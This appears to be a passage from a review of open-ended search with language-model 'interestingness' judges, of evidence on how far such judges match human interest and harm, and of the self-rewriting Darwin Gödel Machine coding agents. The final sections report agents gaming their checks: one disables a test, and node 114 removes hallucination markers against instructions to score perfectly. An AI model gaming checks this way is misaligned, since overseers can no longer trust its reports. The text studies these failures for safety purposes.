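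Finally, the algorithm multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all had the same learning progress, the boring ones would take up 86 per cent of training without the judge and 0.6 per cent with it. A boring task can still be sampled, but it would need more than 1,000 times the learning-progress weight of an interesting one to be sampled more often.

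### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers chose 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones that repeated these with larger numbers and 1,023 that they assumed the agent would always fail. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms where the agent follows instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. The judge was GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI.

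The third environment, AI2-THOR, is a realistic kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. Here GPT-4 proposed new tasks itself and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. The two comparison methods received randomly generated tasks.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over 10 runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent, or 60 per cent in the kitchen environment.

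| Environment | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Adding the language model helped the agent learn. In Crafter, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly practised them. In both Crafter and BabyAI, the language model worked about as well as a hand-written list of interesting tasks.

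The results are weaker evidence that the model has a general sense of what people find interesting. The Crafter prompt contained three worked examples, and one of them marked collecting two or three pieces of wood as boring for an agent that could already collect one. The 90 boring tasks were all repeats of this kind, so GPT-3 only had to copy the pattern from the prompt. The kitchen prompt contained no examples, but the comparison methods in that test practised random tasks that were often too difficult. OMNI's advantage may therefore have come as much from suggesting feasible tasks as from suggesting interesting ones.

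Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model with a distance measure. They converted each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and treated tasks in the same cluster as boring repeats. This did as well as the language model on numerical repeats, but significantly worse once they added 105 compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The description of a compound task is longer and its embedding lies further from the others, so the task looks new even though an agent that can already do both parts has little to learn from it.

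The language model made a different kind of mistake when Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms as boring, as a person might. But the agent received each description as an unordered set of words with no information about their meanings, so it had to learn "gather" and "collect" separately. The agent learned 307 tasks with GPT-3 as judge, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, and 389 with the hand-written list. After Zhang and colleagues explained the agent's limitation in GPT-3's prompt, the agent learned 393.

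The researchers could easily correct the problem once the comparison with the hand-written list had alerted them to it. They acknowledge that nobody could write such a list for every domain. Without one, a designer might see steady learning and not realise that the judge was wrong about what the agent needed.

### From fixed task lists to programs

These experiments are now dated, since their judges were models from 2020 and 2023. Except in the kitchen experiment, the judge could only choose from a list of tasks that people had written. In OMNI-EPIC, language models write the tasks, including the simulated world. One model reads a sample of earlier tasks, both successes and failures, and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another turns the description into a Python program that builds the bridge, rewards the agent for advancing and ends the attempt if it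 falls off. If the program does not compile, the model has up to five attempts to repair it.

A second interestingness judge then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it classifies the task as uninteresting, the algorithm discards the task before any agent trains on it, whereas OMNI still gave boring tasks a small chance of selection. Faldor and colleagues include this second check because the model that proposes tasks is given only part of the archive, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

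The hope for systems like OMNI-EPIC is that they will eventually create any environment a computer can simulate, installing or even writing their own simulators. The first version writes code for only one physics simulator, PyBullet, and trains a wheeled robot with six possible actions. For now, these limits do more to keep the tasks harmless than the language model that judges whether they are interesting, and the long-term plan is to remove the limits.

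Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, used a language model to decide what enters a quality-diversity archive. In one task, language models write programs for a pursuer and an evader. The algorithm finds the archived programs whose embeddings are most similar to a new program's and asks the model whether the new program is truly different from them. If so, it enters the archive. Otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it performs better. This works like MAP-Elites without a grid, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. Dharna and colleagues ran all the generated code in a sandbox because it was unknown and untested.

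### QD-Rec: an archive that grows without becoming more varied

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies a similar admission rule to recommendations. Each candidate is an item from a fixed, finite list together with a written reason for choosing it, such as a company Disney might buy and the case for buying it. There is no limit to the number of possible reasons.

In each round, the algorithm picks an item that looks promising or differs from those already in the archive. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5 in the main experiment, writes a new reason, using three earlier candidates as inspiration. GPT-5.6 scores the new reason from 0 to 10 and compares it with its three nearest neighbours. If it judges the new reason meaningfully different, the algorithm adds the reason to the archive regardless of its score. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 compares the new reason with its nearest neighbour,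 without knowing which is new, and the algorithm keeps the better one in the archive.

Each run lasted 1,000 evaluations. The archive kept growing, but its average diversity changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between all pairs of embeddings in the archive. They think it levelled off probably because the language model selects which entries to admit, with no minimum distance required between embeddings. New entries can then be distinct ideas within the region the archive already covers.

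Their explanation is plausible, because an average over pairs is a poor measure of what happens inside a region. Suppose 11 robots stand at equal intervals along a line 10 units long. The average distance between pairs is 4.0. With 101 robots on the same line, it is 3.4, although the archive is nine times as large. The average would be much the same whether the extra candidates were useful refinements or trivial repeats. People could tell these apart by reading pairs of early and late entries and judging whether the later reasons are new.

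Some of the reasons in the archive may be repetitive. The algorithm shows the judge only three neighbours, which it finds by comparing the text of the item and the reason together, so a reason that repeats one for a very different company may never appear beside the original. But the judge did reject many candidates. The final archive averaged 82 entries for an online course subscription, one of the products in a marketing task, and 789 for a researcher looking for papers relevant to an AI start-up.

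The quality scores also depend on the judge. On possible acquisitions for Disney, the full method averaged 2.91 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for a version that chose items at random and wrote each reason without seeing earlier ones. Ishida and colleagues also tested all the versions on children's books, measuring quality by real readers' ratings. The full method had no clear advantage there, and all versions averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. The ratings were for the books alone, so a better reason for reading one could not raise its score. The test leaves open whether the gains elsewhere reflect better recommendations or, as with other learned judges, partly the judge's own errors.

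Earle and colleagues have more direct evidence on what a judge adds to variety. In one series of experiments with their rebuilt Picbreeder, they replaced a growing share of the model's selections with random ones, which hardly changed how varied the pictures were. Visual variety was 0.614 when the model made every selection and 0.610 when all selections were random, while caption variety was 0.696 and 0.700. The model's choices did make the pictures slightly more recognisable. A score for how well the archive depicted a list of common objects fell from 0.087 with the model's selections to 0.082 with random ones.

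### A constraint that does not ask about harm

An interestingness judge constrains a search by narrowing what the search pursues. The systems differ in when they apply the judge and what they do with the candidates it rejects.

| System | When the judge acts | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Before each new phase of training | The task's sampling weight drops to a thousandth |
| OMNI-EPIC | After a model writes the task, before an agent trains on it | The algorithm discards the task |
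| Foundation Model Self-Play, quality-diversity version | After a model writes the program | The program must outperform its nearest neighbour |
| QD-Rec | After the candidate receives a quality score | The candidate must win a comparison with its nearest neighbour |

OMNI-EPIC has the most useful arrangement for safety, because the judge can stop a task before any agent attempts it. The last two systems can still accept a rejected candidate if it performs well. This makes sense for novelty, since a better version of a familiar idea is worth keeping, but a safety gate would have to remove this second route to keep out unsafe programs that perform well. QD-Rec does keep a candidate out of the archive when the software cannot interpret the judge's answer, which a safety gate would also need to do.

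None of these judges is required to consider harm. OMNI's kitchen prompt defines interesting tasks as novel, diverse, different from what the agent can already do and "at least worth learning". In one example, the agent could already find an apple, a knife and a potato, and GPT-4 suggested that it learn to pick up the knife and slice the potato. These tasks are sensible in a simulated kitchen, but nothing in the prompt would lead the model to judge them differently if the agent were a real robot in a kitchen with a child.

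Filtering for interest could increase the share of harmful tasks. Suppose a generator proposes 900 boring tasks, of which 1 per cent are harmful, and 100 interesting ones, of which 5 per cent are. Without a judge, 14 of the 1,000 tasks are harmful, or 1.4 per cent. A perfect judge of interestingness keeps only the 100 interesting tasks, which raises the harmful share to 5 per cent but reduces the number of harmful tasks to 5. If the search then generates more tasks to replace the discarded ones, that number rises as well. The share would fall instead if harmful tasks were more common among the boring ones. Any increase might also be smaller if the model did not count harmful skills as "worth learning", since its training text contains human views about those too.

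Zhang and colleagues address safety in a short appendix. They warn that open-ended algorithms are unpredictable and may produce results that conflict with human values, and they say that how to use them safely is an open research question. They suggest updating the interestingness judge with human feedback, much as developers train chatbots on people's preferences. They also suggest that feedback from an AI model could be used, "minimizing the chance of selecting potentially dangerous tasks". They did not test either idea, and they call for research into how well such methods would work.

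They also expect that a task generator trained to score highly with the judge would eventually exploit its errors. More human ratings could correct these errors, adapt the judge to a particular domain and train it on skills it does not yet assess well.

Zhang and colleagues cite two methods from 2023 that add feedback to quality-diversity search. Quality-diversity search with human feedback learns a measure of variety from people's judgments of which candidates resemble each other. Quality-diversity search with AI feedback, the method used in the search for stories and opinion pieces described earlier, has a language model as the judge.

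Both methods show how feedback can replace a formula that a designer would otherwise have to write. They do not test Zhang and colleagues' safety proposal, because the feedback concerns resemblance, quality and style. A judge trained on such feedback could learn to recognise original stories very well without learning anything about dangerous tasks. For it to learn to distinguish harm from interest, a designer would have to ask raters about harm as a separate question and show them tasks that are both harmful and interesting.

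## How far interestingness judges share human values

People often sense that a task will be useful later, even when they cannot explain why. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI on the idea that a language model can imitate this sense. Sheth and colleagues agree that language models implicitly learn human preferences from their training data, but object that such a judge may still be misaligned with human values. A search that relied on it could produce results that are new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive.

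An interestingness judge can share human values in three senses. It may predict what people find interesting, it may rate things as interesting for the same reasons people do, or it may have learned people's moral values and so reject candidates they would consider harmful. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model might predict people's ratings of mathematics problems from the length of the text alone, and two chemists with the same interests may disagree about which of those interests it is right to pursue.

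### Ratings of mathematics problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with two groups of people: 63 crowdsourced participants with some college mathematics, and 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The competitors' answers mainly concern the reasons for their interest.

The crowdsourced participants rated problems from American school competitions and versions that the researchers had altered, for example by changing the numbers or removing a step. Each person saw 10 of the 18 problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and how difficult it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The models received similar instructions and rated every problem 20 times.

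For each model, Mishra and colleagues calculated R², the squared correlation between the model's average ratings and the human averages. R² is 1 if one set of averages predicts the other perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 and was highest for Mistral's models. The researchers used the agreement between random halves of the human sample, which was 0.72, as a ceiling.

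A value of 0.78 is above that ceiling, but the ceiling is too low for this comparison. It comes from half-samples of only about 30 people, whose averages are noisier than the whole-sample averages with which the models were compared. A standard correction for sample size raises the ceiling to about 0.92, so a model could match people more closely than this one did. The set of problems was also small and included "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers added as a dull control. One or two extreme items like this can raise a correlation considerably.

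Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. The averages are identical, but the model's ratings don't reflect the disagreement among people. To measure such differences, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings in one set must move to match the other set. In the example, two ratings move by 30 points and one stays where it is, so the distance is 20. The table gives the average distance over all the problems.

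| Ratings compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the human sample | 9.5 |
| People and Mistral 7B, the closest single model | 12.4 |
| People and DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| People and GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| People and o3, the most distant single model | 21.9 |
| People and the best pool of models | 9.1 |

As expected, 20 answers from one model vary less than the answers of dozens of people. A search that uses a single model as its judge may therefore discard candidates that a sizeable minority of people would have kept.

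Pooling ratings from several models largely removed the gap. The best pool combined three Mistral models with o3, which was the furthest from people on its own but evidently supplied some of the variety that the other three lacked. Not every combination worked. For example, GPT-5 and o3 together were still 20.6 points from people. The best of the 4,083 possible pools of the 12 models might have won partly by luck, but when the researchers chose pools on some of the problems and tested them on the rest, the distance was still about 9.1 points.

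An open-ended search has to judge machine-generated candidates, and on these the agreement between models and people almost disappeared. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and collected 360 ratings of 24 problems from 30 new participants. People found many of the problems interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 for the problems from each of the three models. But the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. Models that had agreed with people about human-written problems did no better than the others.

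This is a weak test because it used only 24 problems. The correlation may also be lower because none of them was as dull as 28 + 13. But the test's conditions are the closest to those in a search, so a designer should not assume that agreement on human-written examples will hold there.

### Choosing between pictures

Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, made a similar comparison with 1,000 photographs from Flickr. They first asked five crowd workers about each picture, "Is this image interesting to you?" Both the workers and GPT-4o said yes to almost everything. They agreed on 92.9 per cent of the pictures, but a judge that always said yes would have agreed with the workers about as often. If a search asks its judge about one candidate at a time, the judge could likewise approve almost everything and filter out very little.

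The researchers then formed 2,500 random pairs and asked which picture in each was more interesting. At least four of the five workers agreed on 56.3 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. For 36 per cent of the pairs it chose the second picture both times, so Abdullahu and Grabner dropped them and kept the other 1,599.

GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers on 66.2 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 73.8 per cent where at least four workers had made the same choice and 56.5 per cent where they were more divided. The researchers had dropped the pairs where GPT-4o's answer depended only on the order of the two options. It would have matched the workers on about half of those, so including them would lower the overall agreement to about 60 per cent.

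GPT-4o predicted interest better than earlier methods did. But where the workers agreed, choosing the picture with more Flickr comments matched them 68 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did only about six percentage points better.

### Whether the reasons match

The mathematics ratings are indirect evidence that models and people have different reasons for finding problems interesting. Mishra and colleagues calculated R² between each participant's ratings of interest and difficulty. It averaged 0.47 and varied widely between people. It was 0.86 for GPT-5 and at least 0.9 for the four models they class as reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These models seem to treat interest and difficulty as nearly the same thing. Some of the gap may come from averaging a model's repeated ratings, which removes random variation that remains in a single person's answers.

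A search guided by such a judge would tend to make its tasks harder and harder, and might discard an easy problem with an elegant solution that the Olympiad competitors might well have kept. The reasons they gave most often for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution was elegant, and that it required no sophisticated techniques.

The competitors also rated how important 11 possible reasons were to them in general, on a four-point scale. For every reason, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". The researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, and most models used only one or two points of the scale for each reason. Only two Mistral models came close to the human pattern.

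This is evidence of a mismatch, but the ratings and the reasons came from different people looking at different problems. Most of the Olympiad problems had only one or two human ratings, too few to compare with a model's. So the study cannot show whether a model that agrees with a group of people about which problems are interesting also disagrees with those same people about why.

The explanations in the picture study also suggest that GPT-4o and the workers may have valued different things. In one pair, all five workers preferred a photograph of a bird, with comments such as "I like birds". GPT-4o consistently chose a metal sculpture of an insect and praised its design and craftsmanship. It also chose some pictures that the workers never preferred, citing their vivid colour or action. However, most of the workers' explanations were too short to analyse, and a written explanation, whether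 from a person or a model, may not describe what led to the choice.

Average agreement is also a poor guide to which candidates a judge will get wrong. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 language models with human raters on 1,600 summaries of news articles. The models' estimates of quality correlated with the humans' at 0.37. The researchers then looked for ratings that were erratic even after allowing for the summary's quality and the rater's strictness. The correlation between the cases that were hard for people and those that were hard for the models was only 0.15. A designer who reviews only the candidates that people find hard to judge would therefore miss many of the model's mistakes.

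### Theorems and research proposals

Another way to study interest is to look at what experts choose as they work. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results at the top of each file. The main judge was a language model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B, which rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. Given a listed theorem and an unlisted one from the same subfield, the judge ranked the listed one higher 76 per cent of the time. A formula that combined measurable features, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement, did so 78 per cent of the time, and combining the judge with the formula raised this to 81 per cent.

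The judge did best on curated lists of important theorems. Gangloff attributes this to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey as landmarks. That knowledge helps it recognise established achievements, but probably helps less the further a search moves from them. The judge did not seem to rely on having memorised particular papers, since it did, if anything, better on papers that appeared after its release.

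The judge was weaker at telling a valuable result from minor variations on it, which is the task OMNI uses a judge for. Gangloff took 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of them, for example by weakening a result or restricting it to a special case. After he removed the most trivial variants, the judge ranked the real result above its variants in 45 per cent of groups, compared with 26 per cent for a random choice.

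Newer models have not clearly acquired researchers' taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, some released in July 2026. The models searched the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The study compared these with papers people published in the same areas in 2026, matching elements such as the problem, approach and research plan. The proposals matched the human papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another. They came closer on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches.

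A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that researchers have overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals did worse than the papers, especially on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst.

This evidence is about proposing ideas, which may be a different skill from judging them. Mishra and colleagues had models write competition problems, and the models whose ratings were closer to people's did not write more interesting problems. The newest models in the two studies that collected ratings of interest date from 2025, so their figures may understate what current judges can do.

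### Whose interests a judge reflects

Mishra and colleagues told people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting. Abdullahu and Grabner paid their workers one cent per answer. A judge that agrees with either group may not agree with beginners, professional mathematicians or art critics.

Within a profession, taste may be fairly uniform. Gangloff fitted a single set of weights to three ways in which the Mathlib community singles out theorems. These shared weights kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the predictive power of weights fitted to each way separately. Gangloff found no distinct tastes among subfields such as algebra and probability, and only small differences between individual authors.

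Culture may matter more. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compares questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that six language models wrote when told to write as if from each country. In style, the models' questions were closest to the human questions from Western countries and furthest from those from East Asia. They also varied less between countries than the human questions did.

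The pattern was different for topics. Borah and colleagues counted how often people in each country asked about each of 16 topics, and had the models rank the topics by how curious people there would be about them. The best model's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.17 with the human ones. The other five models' correlations were slightly negative on average, including GPT-5's at −0.22. There was no regional pattern, since even the best model had a negative correlation for the United Kingdom. The models hardly predicted anyone's interests, so they were not simply reproducing Western ones. But the counts are an imperfect measure of curiosity, because people may ask about a topic when they need an answer rather than because it fascinates them.

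*The American Ghost in the Machine* lists several ways to adapt a model to a culture, such as changing the language of the prompt or telling the model which culture to represent. Abdullahu and Grabner tried something like the second with GPT-4o, telling it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. All eight descriptions produced the same choices on the 116 pairs of everyday pictures that remained after they removed order effects. The descriptions did affect choices between more stereotyped pictures, such as a blue car and a pink flower. A designer therefore cannot assume that naming a group in the prompt will make the judge represent that group's interests.

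Training can fit a judge to a particular community more directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge that learned from citations to predict which research would have more impact, including in later years and unfamiliar fields. Such a judge reflects the preferences of the scientists who cite papers, and they may cite a dangerous discovery as often as a beneficial one.

### The judge as a first guess

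An imperfect judge can still provide useful human priors, which are initial assumptions about what people value that a designer can revise later. In Gangloff's experiments, the judge's ratings added information beyond measurable features. He suggests combining the two, then adjusting the result to the community or person the system works for. This supports using the judge to choose what a search tries next, where a mistake mostly wastes effort.

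The objection from Sheth and colleagues is more serious when nobody revises the first guess. They also warn that people who see a stream of machine-made results may gradually adapt their preferences to them. If that happened, a judge could come to agree with people more over the years without improving. One way to check would be to compare its ratings with those of people who had not seen the system's results.

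### Why matching interests does not screen out harm

Even a judge that predicted everyone's interests perfectly would not be a safety filter, because people find many dangerous things interesting. A mutation that allows a virus to infect a new species may fascinate a virologist who would be horrified if anyone released the mutated virus. An accurate judge of interest would rate the mutation highly.

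A judge that shared people's reasons for finding something interesting could still favor dangerous ideas. The 11 reasons on the Olympiad list include new ideas, surprising results, elegance and usefulness for other problems, but none concerns what would happen if someone used the solution. A new way to make a nerve agent could have all four of these qualities. It could also require no sophisticated techniques, which is another criterion on the list, and this would make it more dangerous because more people could use it.

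The experiments on interestingness cannot show whether a judge would keep out harmful candidates, because they were not designed to test harmful ones. They mostly used school mathematics, everyday photographs, theorems and computer science. Two judges could rate all of this material identically and still disagree about whether to reject a plan for a biological weapon.

A language model plausibly acquired people's moral views along with their interests, since it learned about both from the same text, and it can often identify a dangerous plan when asked. But those moral views may not affect its ratings of interest. People can likewise read a detailed account of a murder with great interest even though they disapprove of murder.

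### Measuring reluctance separately

Developers also train language models to refuse some harmful requests. A judge with this training might reject a dangerous task even if the prompt asked only whether it was interesting. Rejecting such tasks would be useful, but it would make the judge worse at predicting interest. The table illustrates this with invented ratings of four tasks.

| Task | People's interest | Judge that predicts interest | Judge that is reluctant about harm |
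|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and dull | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless and interesting | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmful and dull | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful and interesting | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The judge that predicts interest has an R² of 1 with people's ratings. The reluctant judge has an R² of only 0.21, but it is the only one that would keep the harmful and interesting task out of the archive. A designer who chose the judge with the higher R² would therefore choose the less safe one. Further training on people's ratings of interest could also make a judge less reluctant if the examples included harmful tasks that people found interesting.

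Safety training may also reduce variety. Borah and colleagues suggest that it may "sanitize" larger models' answers towards generic, Western patterns, which could partly explain why these models matched people's curiosity less well than a small one. They did not measure whether the models were reluctant to show interest in dangerous subjects.

A researcher could measure a judge's reluctance to accept harmful tasks by writing pairs of tasks that people find equally interesting, one harmful and one harmless. If the judge accepts 80 of 100 harmless tasks and 15 of their harmful counterparts, harm affects its decisions, but as a safety gate it would still let through 15 per cent of the harmful tasks. Testing it on harmless tasks that only sound dangerous, such as designing a test for a poison, would show how much useful novelty it rejects because of this reluctance.

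The researcher should also divide some harmful tasks into steps that look harmless on their own, because a search may reach a dangerous result through a series of acceptable candidates. The results would apply only to the model and prompt tested. Switching to a cheaper judge or rewording the question could change the miss rate, even if the judge agreed with people just as much about what is interesting.

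## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

OMNI used a language model to pick out interesting tasks. Some of the same researchers later built a search without this step. Its candidates are coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple agent and let it write modified versions of itself, which then wrote further versions. The search kept the versions that worked and measured how well each solved programming problems. In a side experiment, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the test.

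The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system makes the change first and then tests the result, which means a change can pass the test without being an improvement.

### How an agent enters the archive

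The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The language model never changed, and the agents could modify only the code around it, such as the tools, the prompts and the order of the agent's steps.

In each round, the search picks a parent from the archive. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve and describes one general improvement to the parent's code. The parent then makes that improvement, and the result is its child. One influential child could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file.

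A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, which the experimenters check on 10 programming problems. About half of the children met this minimal criterion in the main experiment. An agent that cannot edit code cannot produce descendants, so excluding it removes no stepping stones. The criterion does nothing for safety, and it admits children that perform worse than their parents.

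### How the search picks parents

Each agent in the archive has a weight that depends on a, the share of problems it solves, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table shows an invented archive of three agents.

| Problems solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
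|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 4% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 55% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |

The agent that solves 40 per cent is the most likely parent because the search has tried fewer modifications of it. Zhang and colleagues call the second part of the formula a novelty bonus, but it does not compare agents with one another. It uses no behaviour descriptor, so an agent that works exactly like 20 others gets the full bonus if it has no children yet.

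An agent's selection weight never falls to 0, even if the agent solves nothing. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, describes new versions as branching off from any agent in the archive. The only exception is an agent with a perfect score, which the published rule excludes from selection.

Keeping weak agents proved useful. In the main experiment, the best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that admitted only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

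### The sandbox, the time limits and the record

The agents could not edit the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents. Zhang and colleagues say they kept it fixed because evolving it as well might take exponentially more computation. This restriction was also a safety limit, because it stopped any agent from rewriting the rules to make itself the only parent.

All the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited network access, and could not modify the host computer. Each run had a strict time limit. These constraints do not depend on anyone judging whether an agent is safe, so they also apply to agents whose faults nobody has noticed. Zhang and colleagues also kept the evolved agents out of real software development.

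The archive also recorded each agent's parent, the changes to its code and its test results. People can use this record to find the change that introduced a fault and go back to an earlier version, but it does not prevent faults. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. However, their benchmarks measured coding ability, and dedicated safety tests on self-evolving agents came later.

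The instructions for o1 included the private tests that decided whether an agent had solved a problem, so o1 could have cheated by suggesting changes that put the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign of this.

### What the agents achieved in 80 rounds

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in the test sample, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, and compared the system with simpler versions of itself.

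| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system hardly improved without its archive, so a designer who removed the archive to stop old faults from returning would lose most of the improvement.

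The SWE-bench scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. At least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Zhang and colleagues had chosen this version of SWE-bench because they believed all its problems were solvable. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that benchmark.

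The audit makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but its findings do not fully account for the improvement. The first and last agents used the same language model, so both had the same knowledge of the problems from training, although better tools may have helped the last agent use that knowledge. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. Since it had evolved without any Polyglot problems, at least some of its improvement was general.

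### An experiment on invented tool use

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a long history of earlier steps, it sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed without running any. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a remedy. They kept most of the settings from the main experiment but changed the score. They evaluated each agent on only three SWE-bench problems, expecting that an agent that fabricated tool use on one would do so on others.

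To detect hallucinated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool. A checker then searched the model's own text for these markers and counted any it found as a hallucination, because the model had imitated a tool call.

On each problem, an agent earned one point for not hallucinating and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Without the second point, an agent could have got full marks by never using tools. The final score was the average over the three problems.

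Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them. They report that when the functions were not hidden, agents more often hacked the objective by raising the score without solving the problem. The researchers do not say how much more often.

The search ran for 150 rounds. The second-best agent, node 96, scored an average of 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use so that the code could better detect imitated tool calls. They then tried various remedies, such as deleting an imitated call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this real progress but not a complete solution.

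Even this remedy could have made the checker's result misleading, because deleting an imitation also deletes the markers in it. The agent is more reliable only if it then runs the tool or reports that it has not. The second point in the score gives some protection against a fix that does neither.

Node 114 achieved a perfect score of 2 after two modifications to the first agent. The second modification replaced the markers with a different way of recording tool use, although the instructions forbade changing them. The checker still searched for the old markers and found none, so it reported no hallucinations even though the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

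According to The Decoder, the system removed the markers deliberately. The code does not show whether that is true. A comment in it describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which could be an ordinary attempt to tidy up the record. The agent would have received the same score whatever the reason for the change.

### Where the pressure came from

Node 114's reward came entirely from its score, and the search did not measure how different an agent was from others, so novelty does not explain its success. Two modifications were enough, so long selection for the score was not necessary either. The experiment therefore adds to the evidence about systems that optimise a measured objective, but it does not show that a search for novelty tends to find a checker's errors.

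The archive did play a part. Node 114's parent was a direct child of the first agent. If the researchers numbered the agents in order of creation, node 114 appeared late in the run, so the search must have gone back to the start of the family tree after more than 100 rounds. It could do this only because the archive had kept those early agents.

The archive could also have spread the hack. Its admission test checks only whether an agent can edit code, so a hacked agent can enter and become a parent. Any children that inherited its way of recording tool use would also escape detection. It is unclear whether node 114 itself could become a parent. The main experiment excluded perfect scorers, but the paper does not explain how that rule applied to a score with a maximum of 2.

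An agent whose hack fell just short of a perfect score might not have been excluded. If the search halved the scores to fit the selection formula, an agent with a hacked score of 1.9 and no children would have a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for node 96. The search would then develop the hack about as often as the partial remedy.

The same archive made the hack easy to trace. Zhang and colleagues could compare node 114's code with its parent's and find the lines that had removed the markers. They could also have used the full family tree to find every descendant that inherited the change. But someone has to decide to look, and while a perfect score after two modifications is suspicious, a hack that raised the score from 1.2 to 1.4 might go unnoticed among 150 agents.

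The newer *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would make such a fault harder to trace. It lets an agent that failed at a problem study the record of a successful attempt by an agent in another line of descent, then adapt the useful behaviour to its own code. This and other changes raised the Polyglot score of agents built on a small open model from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent.

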